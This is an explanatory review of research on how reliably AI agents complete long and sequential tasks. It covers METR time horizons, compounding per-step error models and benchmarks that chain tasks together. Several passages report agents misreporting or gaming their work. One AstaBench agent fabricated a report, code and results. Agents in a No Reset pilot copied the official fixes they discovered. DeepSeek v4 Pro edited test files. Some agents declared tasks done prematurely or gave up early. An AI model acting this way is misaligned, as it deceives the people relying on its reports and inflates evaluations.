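*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) suggests that METR's time horizons are too low. METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a failed attempt suggests that the task takes longer than the successful times imply. METR had explained in January that it left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

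ErnestScribbler also considered what would happen if all the timings were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another. Horizons would be 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task is really half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves and the trend stays the same. The trend would change if the percentage error grew with task length, which could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this.

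A steady past trend isn't enough to predict future horizons. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's version 1.1 data. The curves fit about equally well but predict very different future horizons.

### Long for a person, short for an agent

METR tries to exclude work that splits easily into independent pieces, such as a thousand separate maths problems, so its time horizons are better evidence about sequential work than a count of steps. METR describes the measure as the amount of *serial* human labour an agent can replace, meaning work in which extra people would not help much.

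But two serial tasks can take a person the same time and require very different numbers of steps from a model. For example, one eight-hour task might involve fixing 96 faults, each of which takes five minutes and appears only after the previous one is fixed. Another might involve seven hours of working out which algorithm to use and one hour of writing it. A model that already knows the algorithm can finish the second task in a couple of steps, but it has no such shortcut through the first. Both count as eight-hour tasks, and success on either lengthens the model's time horizon.

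METR's explanation of why agents are fast suggests that this happens in practice. Agents often write code in one attempt where a person would write, run and correct it several times, and they need to look up less. They therefore take fewer steps than the human completion time implies. A model's horizon can grow because it needs fewer steps, as well as because it can complete longer sequences of them.

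Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon depends heavily on one kind of task. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the model's horizon drops to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from five tasks taken from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that mostly involve optimising something. On four of the five, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Optimisation involves repeated trial and correction, so the newer model may be better at sustained effort. It may also just know more good optimisations, which would raise the horizon by the same amount.

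When an agent attempts the same task repeatedly, its results tend to repeat. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task would be all passes or all fails. The actual share was 83%. If agents failed long tasks mainly through chance slips along the way, the same agent should more often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Much of an agent's success therefore depends on what the particular task requires, and human completion time captures only part of that.

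The fitted curve doesn't explain why success falls as tasks get longer either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compared the logistic curve with exponential decay, which a constant failure rate would produce. The models ranked in much the same order under both curves. The paper treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as measurements of a mechanism.

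METR's tasks also leave out most of what connects one job to the next. The instructions are complete at the start, and success has a clear definition that a program can check. Each attempt begins in a fresh environment, so a shortcut an agent takes in one task never affects the next. METR adds in its January note that every task in the suite was self-contained and none involved several rounds of interaction with a person, although most projects that take people months require collaboration. METR says such tasks can't settle whether an agent with a three-year horizon would match someone who works on a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or would do the whole project alone.

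## Can success over many steps be predicted from success on one?

METR's time horizons show that agents complete longer tasks less often, but not why. The simplest explanation is that a longer task has more places to go wrong. Suppose a task needs $n$ steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, whatever happened before. If a single error ruins the task, the agent completes it with probability

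$$P(\text{success}) = p \times p \times \cdots \times p = p^n$$

Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task in OSWorld 2.0. Some of those calls were probably unnecessary or easy to redo, but 318 is a realistic length for an example. The last column of the table gives the longest task an agent would complete half the time, which is $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps.

| Success per step | Chance of completing 318 steps | Length at 50% success |
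|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4% | 69 steps |
| 99.8% | 53% | 346 steps |
| 99.9% | 73% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 97% | 6,931 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains on short tasks can lead to large gains on long ones. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a benchmark of single questions, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long with a 50% chance of success.

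### Why the average step score isn't enough

The formula doesn't account for agents correcting their own errors. If an agent with a 1% error rate catches and fixes 90% of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error. The effective success rate per step is then $p = 0.999$, and the agent completes the 318 steps 73% of the time instead of 4%. This only works for errors the agent can undo, and it may not be able to undo sending an email, for example.

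An agent's success rate per step can also vary between runs. Suppose an agent understands the instructions correctly in half of its runs and makes no mistakes in them. In the other half, it gets 98% of steps right. Its average is still 99% per step, but on a long task it completes about 50% of its runs, nearly all of them from the first half.

Unequal steps have the opposite effect. On a 318-step task, an agent that always gets the first 317 steps right but can't do the last one has an average step score of 99.7%. The formula gives it a 37% chance of completing the task, but its real chance is zero.

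### Ten steps or thirteen?

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for both steps and whole tasks on small research projects in AI. The agent gets a research question and a detailed description of the experiment, and has to write the code, run it and produce a report. A language model then checks the results against a list of required steps. The best agents completed about 70% of the steps, but no agent completed more than 5% of the whole tasks. On the harder of the two sets of tasks, no agent completed more than one of the 40 tasks (3%).

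Bragg and colleagues explain the difference with the simple formula, since $0.7^{10}$ is about 3%, but they also say that the tasks typically have 10 to 15 steps. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, counted 507 required items in the 40 harder tasks, or 12.7 per task. The best agent in the original study scored 68.2% on those tasks, and $0.682^{12.7}$ is less than 1%. The close match therefore depends on assuming ten steps, and one success in 40 is too little data to distinguish 1% from 3%.

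The step scores may also be too high. One agent in *AstaBench* ran no experiments and made up a report, code and results. It scored 25% on the harder tasks, though it completed none of them.

In September 2026, Li and colleagues reported results for a newer system, their own Qiushi Engine, that test the formula slightly better. They reported that it met 416 of the 507 items (82.1%) and completed four of the 40 tasks. The formula predicts a completion rate of $0.821^{12.7}$, or 8%, which is about three tasks. If the items failed independently, the standard deviation of the task scores would be roughly 0.11, and it was actually 0.12.

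Some of the failures, however, were connected. One task involved using GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 to extract medication details from clinical text. Qiushi Engine had no access to the models it needed, so it also failed items that depended on them, and met only 7 of the 13 items.

The required items are also much larger than single actions. Qiushi Engine averaged 223 tool calls per task, so completing 10% of tasks corresponds to 99% success per call. The same system is 82% reliable per required item and 99% reliable per tool call. A step score is therefore only useful for predicting longer work if the length of that work is counted in the same unit.

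### The half-life of an agent

Human working time offers a common unit. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its 50% time horizon, $T_{50}$, is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of work, measured by how long the task would take a person, then doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes and its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, a ratio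 of about a quarter.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents seldom recover from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly than the formula predicts. They completed about half of the tasks at the 1.5-hour mark. From that, the formula predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. One possible reason is that people are better at correcting earlier failures.

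In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis after seeing a new analysis of METR's data. It used a more flexible curve:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

The constant $s$ sets the time scale. When $k = 1$ the failure rate is constant, and when $k$ is below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of $k$ were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. With $k = 0.6$, the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon. Ord warns that this curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

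An agent's failure rate may only appear to fall during a task, because some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. It completes 75% of the 10-minute tasks. If its failure rate were constant and the same for every task, it would complete 6% of the 100-minute tasks, but it completes 47%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The combined results make the agent seem to become more reliable as it works, although its failure rate is constant within each task.

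Ord mentioned this problem in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that a curve of either METR's form or the newer one can't rule out a failure rate that *rises* within every task, no matter how precisely researchers measure the curve.

### What repeated attempts add

Giving an agent the same task several times helps to separate differences between tasks from chance errors. There are two common ways to report the results. pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of $k$ attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all $k$. If the agent had the same chance $q$ on every task, and its attempts were independent, these would be

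$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-q)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = q^k$$

On *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step tool use, Kimi K3 solved 73.8% of tasks per attempt. If it had been equally likely to solve every task on each attempt, it would have solved 98% at least once in three attempts and 40% all three times. It actually solved 87.6% at least once and 58.8% all three times, so it failed 12% every time and had mixed results on the other 29%. GPT-5.5 showed a similar pattern, solving 83.0% at least once and 57.6% all three times.

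The relevant figure is pass@3 if the agent can try again and something reliably recognises a correct result. It is pass^3 if the agent has to do the same job correctly three times, such as writing a weekly report for three weeks.

If someone picked three different *E-Bench* tasks at random and Kimi K3 attempted each once, its chance of completing all three would be $0.738^3$, or 40%. This is lower than its pass^3, which measures success on three attempts at the same task, because three different tasks are more likely to include one that it can't do. With up to three attempts at each task and a reliable checker, the chance would rise to $0.876^3$, or 67%. Both calculations assume that one task has no effect on the next.

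Repeated attempts at the same task in METR's data mostly have the same outcome, and Zhao used them to allow for differences in difficulty between tasks. This removes the apparent fall in the failure rate, and for some models reverses it. In METR's first set of data, the results pointed to a failure rate that rises during a task for all five of the strongest models. The newer data are less clear. They pointed to a rising rate for three out of five models when Zhao compared only attempts made at different times, but for none of the ten strongest when he used only tasks with measured human times.

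This analysis also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data can't confirm that, because each task has only one length.

### Do models get worse as they go?

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model has a list of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when answering without reasoning first, even the best model made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

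A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on individual turns still fell as the runs went on, so $p$ was not constant.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the models were less accurate by turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the history alone lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes. The largest models lost almost no accuracy over a long, correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

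Models that reason before answering behave differently. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. In a related test, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, which implies about one error in 10,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested could add no more than six. The early failures in this experiment are a poor guide to what the leading models can do, since those models now reason before they answer.

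GPT-5's result is weaker evidence about sequential work than the number of steps suggests. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that several workers could each add up some of the numbers and then combine their totals. The model also never has to decide what to do next, and agents can make many of their mistakes in such decisions.

Zhao used a chain of calculations that is harder to divide up. At each step, the model multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Each of 100 problems came in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version (87%) but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one (72%). If the per-step success rate $p$ were constant, the short-version result would predict 76% success over all 48 steps, but the model was already below that after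 24 steps of the long version.

A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when Zhao compared 48 steps with 96. The largest cause of the drop in both models was the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. So a model can do worse on the same steps because they belong to a longer task. Both models are small and neither used tools, so the size of the effect could be quite different for a leading agent.

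### HORIZON and its breaking points

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called HORIZON by adding depth to some tasks and breadth to others. They collected more than 3,100 runs on four kinds of work. For command-line and database tasks, they added depth in up to eight levels. One command-line extension requires the agent to make a file read-only before making it writable. For web and simulated robot tasks, they added breadth by joining up to four web tasks or five robot tasks.

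Success held up fairly well over the first few levels and then dropped sharply. The drop came earliest in web tasks and later in command-line and database tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline partly to small errors that compound, but if errors compounded at a constant rate, success would fall by less at each level. If an agent completed each level 90% of the time, the second level would lower its success rate by 9 percentage points and the eighth by only 5. The steep later drop implies that the later levels are harder for the agent, perhaps because it loses track of its work or because the added steps are more difficult in themselves.

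A language model sorted the failures into seven categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A database's column names change, and the agent keeps using the old ones |
| Instruction | Told to put a block in the bowl that doesn't match, a robot uses the matching one |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every table records when an entry was created |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data |
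| Accumulated errors | An early table includes deleted records, and every later analysis reuses it |
| Forgetting | The agent filters for new products but later puts a refurbished one in the basket, with the instruction still in its context |
| Memory limit | The agent scrolls down a long list until the first entries drop out of its context window |

Planning errors were the most common. Wang and colleagues found the last three categories mainly in long tasks. These also conflict most directly with a constant $p$, because such failures depend on what happened earlier in the run. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory problems dominate long tasks. But forgetting, memory limits and false assumptions together made up only 27.5% of all failures, so the evidence is stronger for planning than for memory.

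The categories are also a matter of judgement. Two experts who classified 40 failed runs had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model's agreement with one human annotator was higher, at 0.84.

HORIZON's performance curves come from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025. Agents now complete some tasks that take hundreds of tool calls, so the breaking points have probably moved. It is unclear whether newer models still show a sudden drop, and a higher overall score wouldn't show whether they do. Paired experiments, which give an agent the same tasks separately and in sequence, test more directly whether earlier work makes later work harder.

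## What happens when benchmark tasks are joined into longer work?

Running the same tasks both separately and in sequence can show whether earlier work contributed to a failure. If an agent passes a task alone but fails it in the sequence, the task's difficulty alone can't explain the failure.

### Removing the reset

In *No Reset*, Froger and colleagues ran tasks from Gaia2 and SWE-Bench Pro both separately and in sequence, without changing the tasks or graders. In the Gaia2 sequences, up to 20 tasks share one simulated phone, and the agent keeps its conversation, files and memory. If it deletes the wrong contact, that contact is still missing in the next task. In the SWE-Bench Pro sequences, the agent works through up to 40 issues from one project in historical order. It keeps its conversation and home folder but not its earlier patches.

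Correctly solving some Gaia2 tasks makes others impossible, so Froger and colleagues dropped 65 of the 160 tasks in the Execution group, whose tasks mostly require changes to the phone. They kept all 160 in the Search group, which mostly require finding information. They ordered the tasks so that every one remains possible if the agent makes no mistakes, but any mistakes carry over into later tasks.

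Each model attempted every Gaia2 task five times and every SWE-Bench Pro issue three times in each mode. The table shows average success rates, first for tasks attempted separately and then for tasks attempted in sequence.

| | Gaia2 Search | Gaia2 Execution | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% → 86.2% | 83.2% → 80.2% | 51.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% → 92.1% | 70.9% → 68.2% | 53.8% → 53.6% |
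| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3% → 76.0% | 70.1% → 63.8% | 50.4% → 44.3% |

Opus 4.6 lost 1.7 percentage points on average and GPT-5.4 lost 0.3, both small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. On Gaia2, Froger and colleagues found no clear relationship between a task's position in the sequence and the change in its score, so the losses didn't grow steadily as the sequence went on.

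Consistency fell more than average scores. The share of tasks that a model solved in every attempt (pass^k) fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set. On Gaia2 Execution, GPT-5.4's average fell by 2.7 points, but its pass^5 fell from 47.4% to 33.7%. A likely reason is that separate attempts all start from the same blank session, whereas each attempt in a sequence has its own history, so the same request can succeed in one attempt and fail in another depending on what the agent did earlier.

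The pass^k figures come without confidence intervals, and one set of numbers is inconsistent. On SWE-Bench Pro in sequence, GPT-5.4 solved 60.2% of issues at least once in three attempts and 36.9% all three times (pass^3). It solved the other 23.3% at most twice, so its average can't be above 52.4%, but the reported average is 53.6%. If the pass^3 figure is the wrong one, the true fall in pass^3 was at most about 4 points instead of the reported 7.6.

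### What agents carry forward

All three models did less work on each task in a sequence, writing 20% to 60% fewer tokens. On Gaia2 this began with the second task, long before the context window filled up. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models looked at about a quarter to a third fewer files before finishing an issue. Scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, evidently because the models could rely on what they already knew about the project. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut back the most and often made broad edits early. It edited existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 when it worked on the same issues separately.

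Agents on Gaia2 also saved scripts in their home folders and reused them. The phone's contacts app returns ten contacts at a time, so one agent wrote a script that fetched page after page and stopped at 130 contacts. If the phone had 140 contacts, a later search using the script, such as one for Swedish contacts under 40, could miss someone without any error message. Agent A's typed-in delivery charge had a similar flaw, because it worked only until the shop changed its prices.

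Froger and colleagues compared 1,574 runs in which agents had automated this kind of fetching. Runs with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs in which the script checked whether it had fetched everything. The limit may not explain the whole difference, because the comparison pools all models and tasks, and a model that writes careful scripts is probably careful in other ways too.

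Carrying knowledge forward can also inflate scores. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded, a set-up mistake left the project's later history on the machine. The agents discovered this during the early issues, copied the official fixes and reached 100% success by the third issue. None did this in separate runs, where each reset erased what they had discovered.

### Would a larger context window help?

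SWE-Bench Pro sequences don't fit in the 200,000-token context window that Froger and colleagues normally used, so the harness repeatedly compacted the history. Agents did worse with a million-token window, which let them keep the full history. With the larger window, GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points lower than it did on the tasks separately, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points lower and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 15.1 points lower, so losing information through compaction can't be the main problem on these tasks. A very long history seems to be harmful in itself, as Sinha and colleagues found with their running totals.

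With a very small context window of 32,000 tokens, the models' scores on Gaia2 tasks run separately fell by 2 to 12 points. With this window, Opus 4.6 did better on Search tasks when they were run in sequence (88.4%) than when they were run separately (82.8%), perhaps because the scripts it saved kept raw records out of the window.

### Training without resets

Agents usually learn from separate tasks too. Froger and colleagues used Muse Glimmer-30B, a smaller model from Meta, to test whether training on tasks in sequence would help. The model solved 45.8% of SWE-Bench Pro issues when given them separately but only 25.6% in sequence, a much larger drop than the leading models had. Further reinforcement learning on separate phone tasks left the sequential score at 24.4%.

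An alternative training method, Seq-RL, has the model continue a saved session that already contains about 100,000 tokens of mostly unsuccessful work, then do six more tasks without a reset. The reward for each task is 85% its own result and 15% the average result of the tasks after it, so the model earns slightly more when its work helps with later tasks. After this training, Muse Glimmer solved 42.0% of SWE-Bench Pro issues in sequence and 48.0% separately, although the training contained no software tasks. When working in sequence, it also ran tests in 2.7 turns per issue instead of about 1.1.

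Most of the gain came from training with a long history. When Froger and colleagues kept the saved session but trained on one task at a time, the sequential score was 41.3%, almost as high as with training on six tasks in a row. The six-task training mainly made the agent more efficient. The experiment used only one mid-sized model, and a leading model with almost no gap to close would gain less.

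Other benchmarks are designed so that remembering earlier tasks helps. According to Froger and colleagues, MemoryArena links sessions in maths, physics, shopping and travel planning, and CL-Bench contains a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only if it remembers earlier tasks. These benchmarks are useful for comparing memory systems, but they can't show whether keeping the session helps or harms performance on ordinary tasks that don't require it. Seq-RL raised Muse Glimmer's success on MemoryArena's physics tasks from 35% to 55%, while training on separate tasks lowered it to 25%.

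### Chains of desktop tasks

In *ChainWorld*, Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026) joined tasks from the original OSWorld benchmark into 347 chains of two to four tasks. They linked two tasks only if the second would still be possible after the first, and used a language model to reject chains that one person was unlikely to want. They gave agents either the whole chain in one prompt or one task at a time, with 75 steps per task in both cases.

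| | Chains completed, all tasks at once | Chains completed, one task at a time | Tasks completed, all at once | Tasks completed, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 31% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 5% | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 2% | 18% | 23% |

The low completion rates are largely what you would expect from the success rates on individual tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 63% of tasks given one at a time. If failures within a chain were independent, it would complete a chain of $n$ tasks with probability $0.63^n$, which is 40% for two tasks, 25% for three and 16% for four. The three lengths are about equally common, so it would complete roughly 27% of chains overall, slightly below the actual 31%.

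The formula can't show whether GPT-5.5 would have scored higher than 63% on the same tasks separately, and Siu and colleagues didn't run that comparison. Published scores on the original benchmark are much higher, but they also cover tasks outside the 189 used in the chains.

The benefit of getting one task at a time is clearer, though part of it may come from the grading. The grader checks each of these tasks as soon as the agent finishes it, so later damage to an earlier file doesn't lower the score, whereas it checks tasks given in a single prompt all together at the end. With a single prompt, the agent can also divide its steps freely between tasks, and may use too many on the first.

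Siu and colleagues had a language model classify 320 failed runs. In 60% of them, the agent had produced the right kind of file with a wrong value or format. When tasks arrived one at a time, the agent declared a later task done after at most one action in 15% of the failures, compared with 1% when the whole chain came in one prompt.

### Projects that depend on earlier results

Gaia2 and OSWorld tasks are self-contained, so joining them makes a session longer without making each task depend on the previous answer. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tests agents on everyday projects whose later stages use earlier decisions, calculations and files. The 32 projects came from people with varied backgrounds and can take thousands of steps across 70 web applications and 194 other services. The strongest model completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one, and no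 system completed a whole project.

The zero is less striking given that each project has an average of 195 scoring criteria. An agent that had an independent 98% chance of meeting each one would meet all 195 only about 2% of the time. The more informative result is that agents did substantially worse on subtasks inside a project than when given those subtasks separately, under identical criteria. This could be because they had spoiled the inputs at an earlier stage, or because they worked less well in the middle of a long project.

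Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, found a way to separate these two causes. The pipeline analyses videos of fruit flies in which light switches particular neurons on or off. It has seven stages. The agent must:

- track every fly through the video;
- convert the positions to a common scale;
- calculate features of each fly's movement;
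- train a program to locate 21 points on each fly's body;
- train another program to recognise walking;
- work out when each leg is on the ground;
- test whether switching the neurons changes how long the legs stay there, in ten genetic lines of flies.

Agents did each stage separately, then the whole pipeline from one long prompt with the instructions for every stage. Horstmann and colleagues then fed correct inputs into the agents' whole-pipeline programs at different points. The table gives the average score over three attempts for the final stage, the statistical test, where 1.0 is a pass.

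| | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Final stage on its own | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Whole pipeline | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Whole pipeline, with correct fly tracking | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Whole pipeline, with all earlier results correct | 0.93 | 0.83 |

When given correct results from all the earlier stages, GPT-5.4's final stage performed at least as well as it had on its own, and Opus 4.6's regained most of the performance it had lost. The final-stage code was therefore mostly sound, and it failed because the earlier stages passed it incorrect results.

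Some of those earlier results would have been wrong in any case. No agent passed the fly-tracking stage even when that was its only job, so the whole pipeline could be expected to fail. But correct tracking alone barely improved the final score, which means other stages also had errors.

The agents had done several of these stages better in isolation. For the program that locates body points, Opus 4.6's average score fell from 1.38 in isolation to 0.70 in the long project, and GPT-5.4's fell from 1.36 to 0.25. Errors from earlier stages couldn't affect these scores, because Horstmann and colleagues tested the program on separate data. They found that the agents wrote simpler programs in the long project. Opus 4.6 trained for fewer rounds, and GPT-5.4 left out a standard technique for varying the training images that it had always used in isolation. Nearly half of the trained programs that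 agents submitted for locating body points and recognising walking couldn't run in the grader because they broke the required format, which the prompt had specified in both settings.

So the errors that ruined the final stage came partly from earlier stages that were too hard and partly from agents working less carefully because the project was longer. With only three attempts per agent, the exact share from each cause is uncertain. The agents did about as badly on the final test when the prompt gave them only the raw data and the scientific goal, so working out which stages were needed wasn't their difficulty.

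### Adding more dependent work

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) increases the amount of work that depends on earlier steps in stages. Its 1,050 tasks take place in seven simulated business settings, including finance, logistics and manufacturing. A generator adds activities and connects them. For example, parts from one factory order become supplies for later orders. The generator can also change the situation partway through and make earlier results invalid.

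Each task has a scripted solution, which shows that the task is possible. A task's workload is the number of tokens this solution exchanges with the tools, so it doesn't include an agent's wasted steps. The table compares the smallest workloads, up to 64K tokens, with the largest, between 512K and 1M.

| | Local goals met, smallest → largest | Whole tasks completed, smallest → largest |
|---|---|---|
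| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% → 73.4% | 90.0% → 52.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3% → 48.9% | 82.9% → 22.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9% → 56.1% | 74.8% → 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% → 21.3% | 78.6% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% → 34.1% | 51.4% → 1.9% |
| Average | 90.4% → 46.8% | 75.5% → 22.3% |

The fall in the local-goal score is more informative than the fall in whole-task success. The local score measures the share of the work agents complete, so it wouldn't change if they handled each piece as well in a longer task as they do separately.

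Agents often failed because they gave up early. Some submitted a final answer after meeting less than a quarter of the goals, with over half of their tool calls unused. The share of such runs among failed runs with a final answer rose from 2.4% at the smallest workload to 54.0% at the largest. Like GPT-5.5 on OSWorld 2.0, these agents were not stopped by the limit on actions.

Agents also recovered from failed checks less often in larger tasks. Within seven further attempts at the same goal, they fixed 87.9% of these failures in the smallest tasks and 73.0% in the largest. Compaction made it harder to use earlier results. When an activity needed one, 84.5% of first attempts passed if the result was still in the agent's context, compared with 77.2% if compaction had removed it. The agents could look the result up again with their tools, and after further attempts the gap shrank to about two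 percentage points.

After Liu and colleagues matched runs by model, setting and workload, those with compaction nevertheless met 71.3% of their goals, compared with 37.0% for those without it. An agent that stops early never fills its context window, so the runs without compaction include most of those in which the agent gave up, and the difference doesn't show that compaction helps.

Good local work didn't always lead to a finished task. In the finance setting, GPT-5.6 Sol still met 85.8% of its local goals at the largest workload but completed no tasks. In the social-media setting, agents sometimes ran a supplied script correctly and submitted its exact output, but the next activity rejected it, usually because the input came from the wrong earlier source or the audience had already received too much. Such rejections rose from 3.4% to 16.5%.

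The decline is steep, but less steep than a constant failure rate per unit of work would imply. Every task in the largest group has at least eight times the workload of any task in the smallest. Grok 4.6 completed 90% of the smallest tasks, so a constant rate would predict that it completed at most $0.9^8$, or 43%, of the largest. It completed 52.4%. Differences between the settings probably explain the gap. At the largest workload, Grok 4.6 completed more than half of the social-media and document tasks, while no model completed any research or factory task.

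*SkillHorizon* can't show how much of the decline comes from dependence between activities, because its generator adds activities and connections at the same time. Testing equally large tasks without the connections would help separate the two effects. The model ranking may also be specific to this benchmark and its harness. GPT-5.6 Sol came last here but second of seven in *DeliverBench*, a test of professional projects.

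### Finished stages and finished projects

For *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with 13 experts to reconstruct 11 professional projects, including a refinancing, an audit and a home redesign. The projects contain 150 subtasks, and nearly two thirds of the input files arrive after the work has begun. The agent receives the subtasks one after another and builds on its own earlier files, whether or not they are correct. A grader scores the agent's submission for each subtask and then the complete package at the end.

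All seven systems scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the final package than on the subtasks. The best, Claude Opus 5, averaged 79.8 out of 100 on the subtasks and 65.0 on the packages. In one financial project, it averaged 88.4 on the subtasks but scored 54.6 on the package.

The final files show how this can happen. In the same financial project, a client corrected a payment from 48.415 million yuan to 42.492 million. GLM 5.2 recorded the new amount in a note about changes but left the old one in the table used for the calculations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that a client wanted a chest of drawers instead of a dressing table, but its final list of decisions still included keeping the dressing table. Both agents understood the new information but failed to find everything that depended on it.

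An agent can also go back and repair its work. In a forensic accounting project, Opus 5 scored zero on the second subtask because it hadn't submitted a required workbook. During the third, it found that the workbook was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 transactions, from saved results. Its final package scored 84.1, the best of the seven. A benchmark that reset after each subtask, or supplied a correct workbook, would have recorded only the failure.

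The two scores use partly different criteria, so the gap between them doesn't measure decline alone. The final score reuses 1,150 of the 3,828 subtask criteria and adds 485 about whether the files agree with each other and whether the client could use the package. The added criteria don't seem to be the main reason for the lower scores, since the best averages were 73.0 for agreement between files and 74.3 for the package as a whole, compared with 65.7 for the quality of individual files. But the 1,150 reused criteria may be harder than the ones left out. To settle this, Liu and colleagues would have to compare scores on those criteria when the agent first submitted each file with scores at the end.

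Each system also attempted each project only once. A language model did the grading, and its judgements matched those of experts 93% of the time in a check of three projects and one of the seven systems.

### Why do some sequences cost so much more?

The six studies differ in whether later work uses earlier results, and only three compare the same work done separately and in sequence.

| | Models | Later work uses earlier results | Same work also done separately |
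|---|---|---|---|
| *No Reset* | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Muse Glimmer-30B | No | Yes |
| *ChainWorld* | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Kimi 2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Seldom essential | No |
| *HandsOffBench* | Frontier models from several families | Yes | For some subtasks |
| Neuroscience pipeline | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Yes | Yes |
| *SkillHorizon* | Grok 4.6, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | No |
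| *DeliverBench* | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.2, Kimi K3 | Yes | No |

*No Reset* and the neuroscience pipeline study both used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so weaker models can't explain why the losses were small in the first and large in the second. Opus 4.6 also scored only 38% on SWE-Milestone when it had to build on its own code. An agent can apparently work through a long, cluttered session with little harm to its average score and still do badly when its next task needs the last one's result. A failed task in *No Reset* usually makes the next one no harder, while one bad stage in the pipeline can spoil every stage after it.

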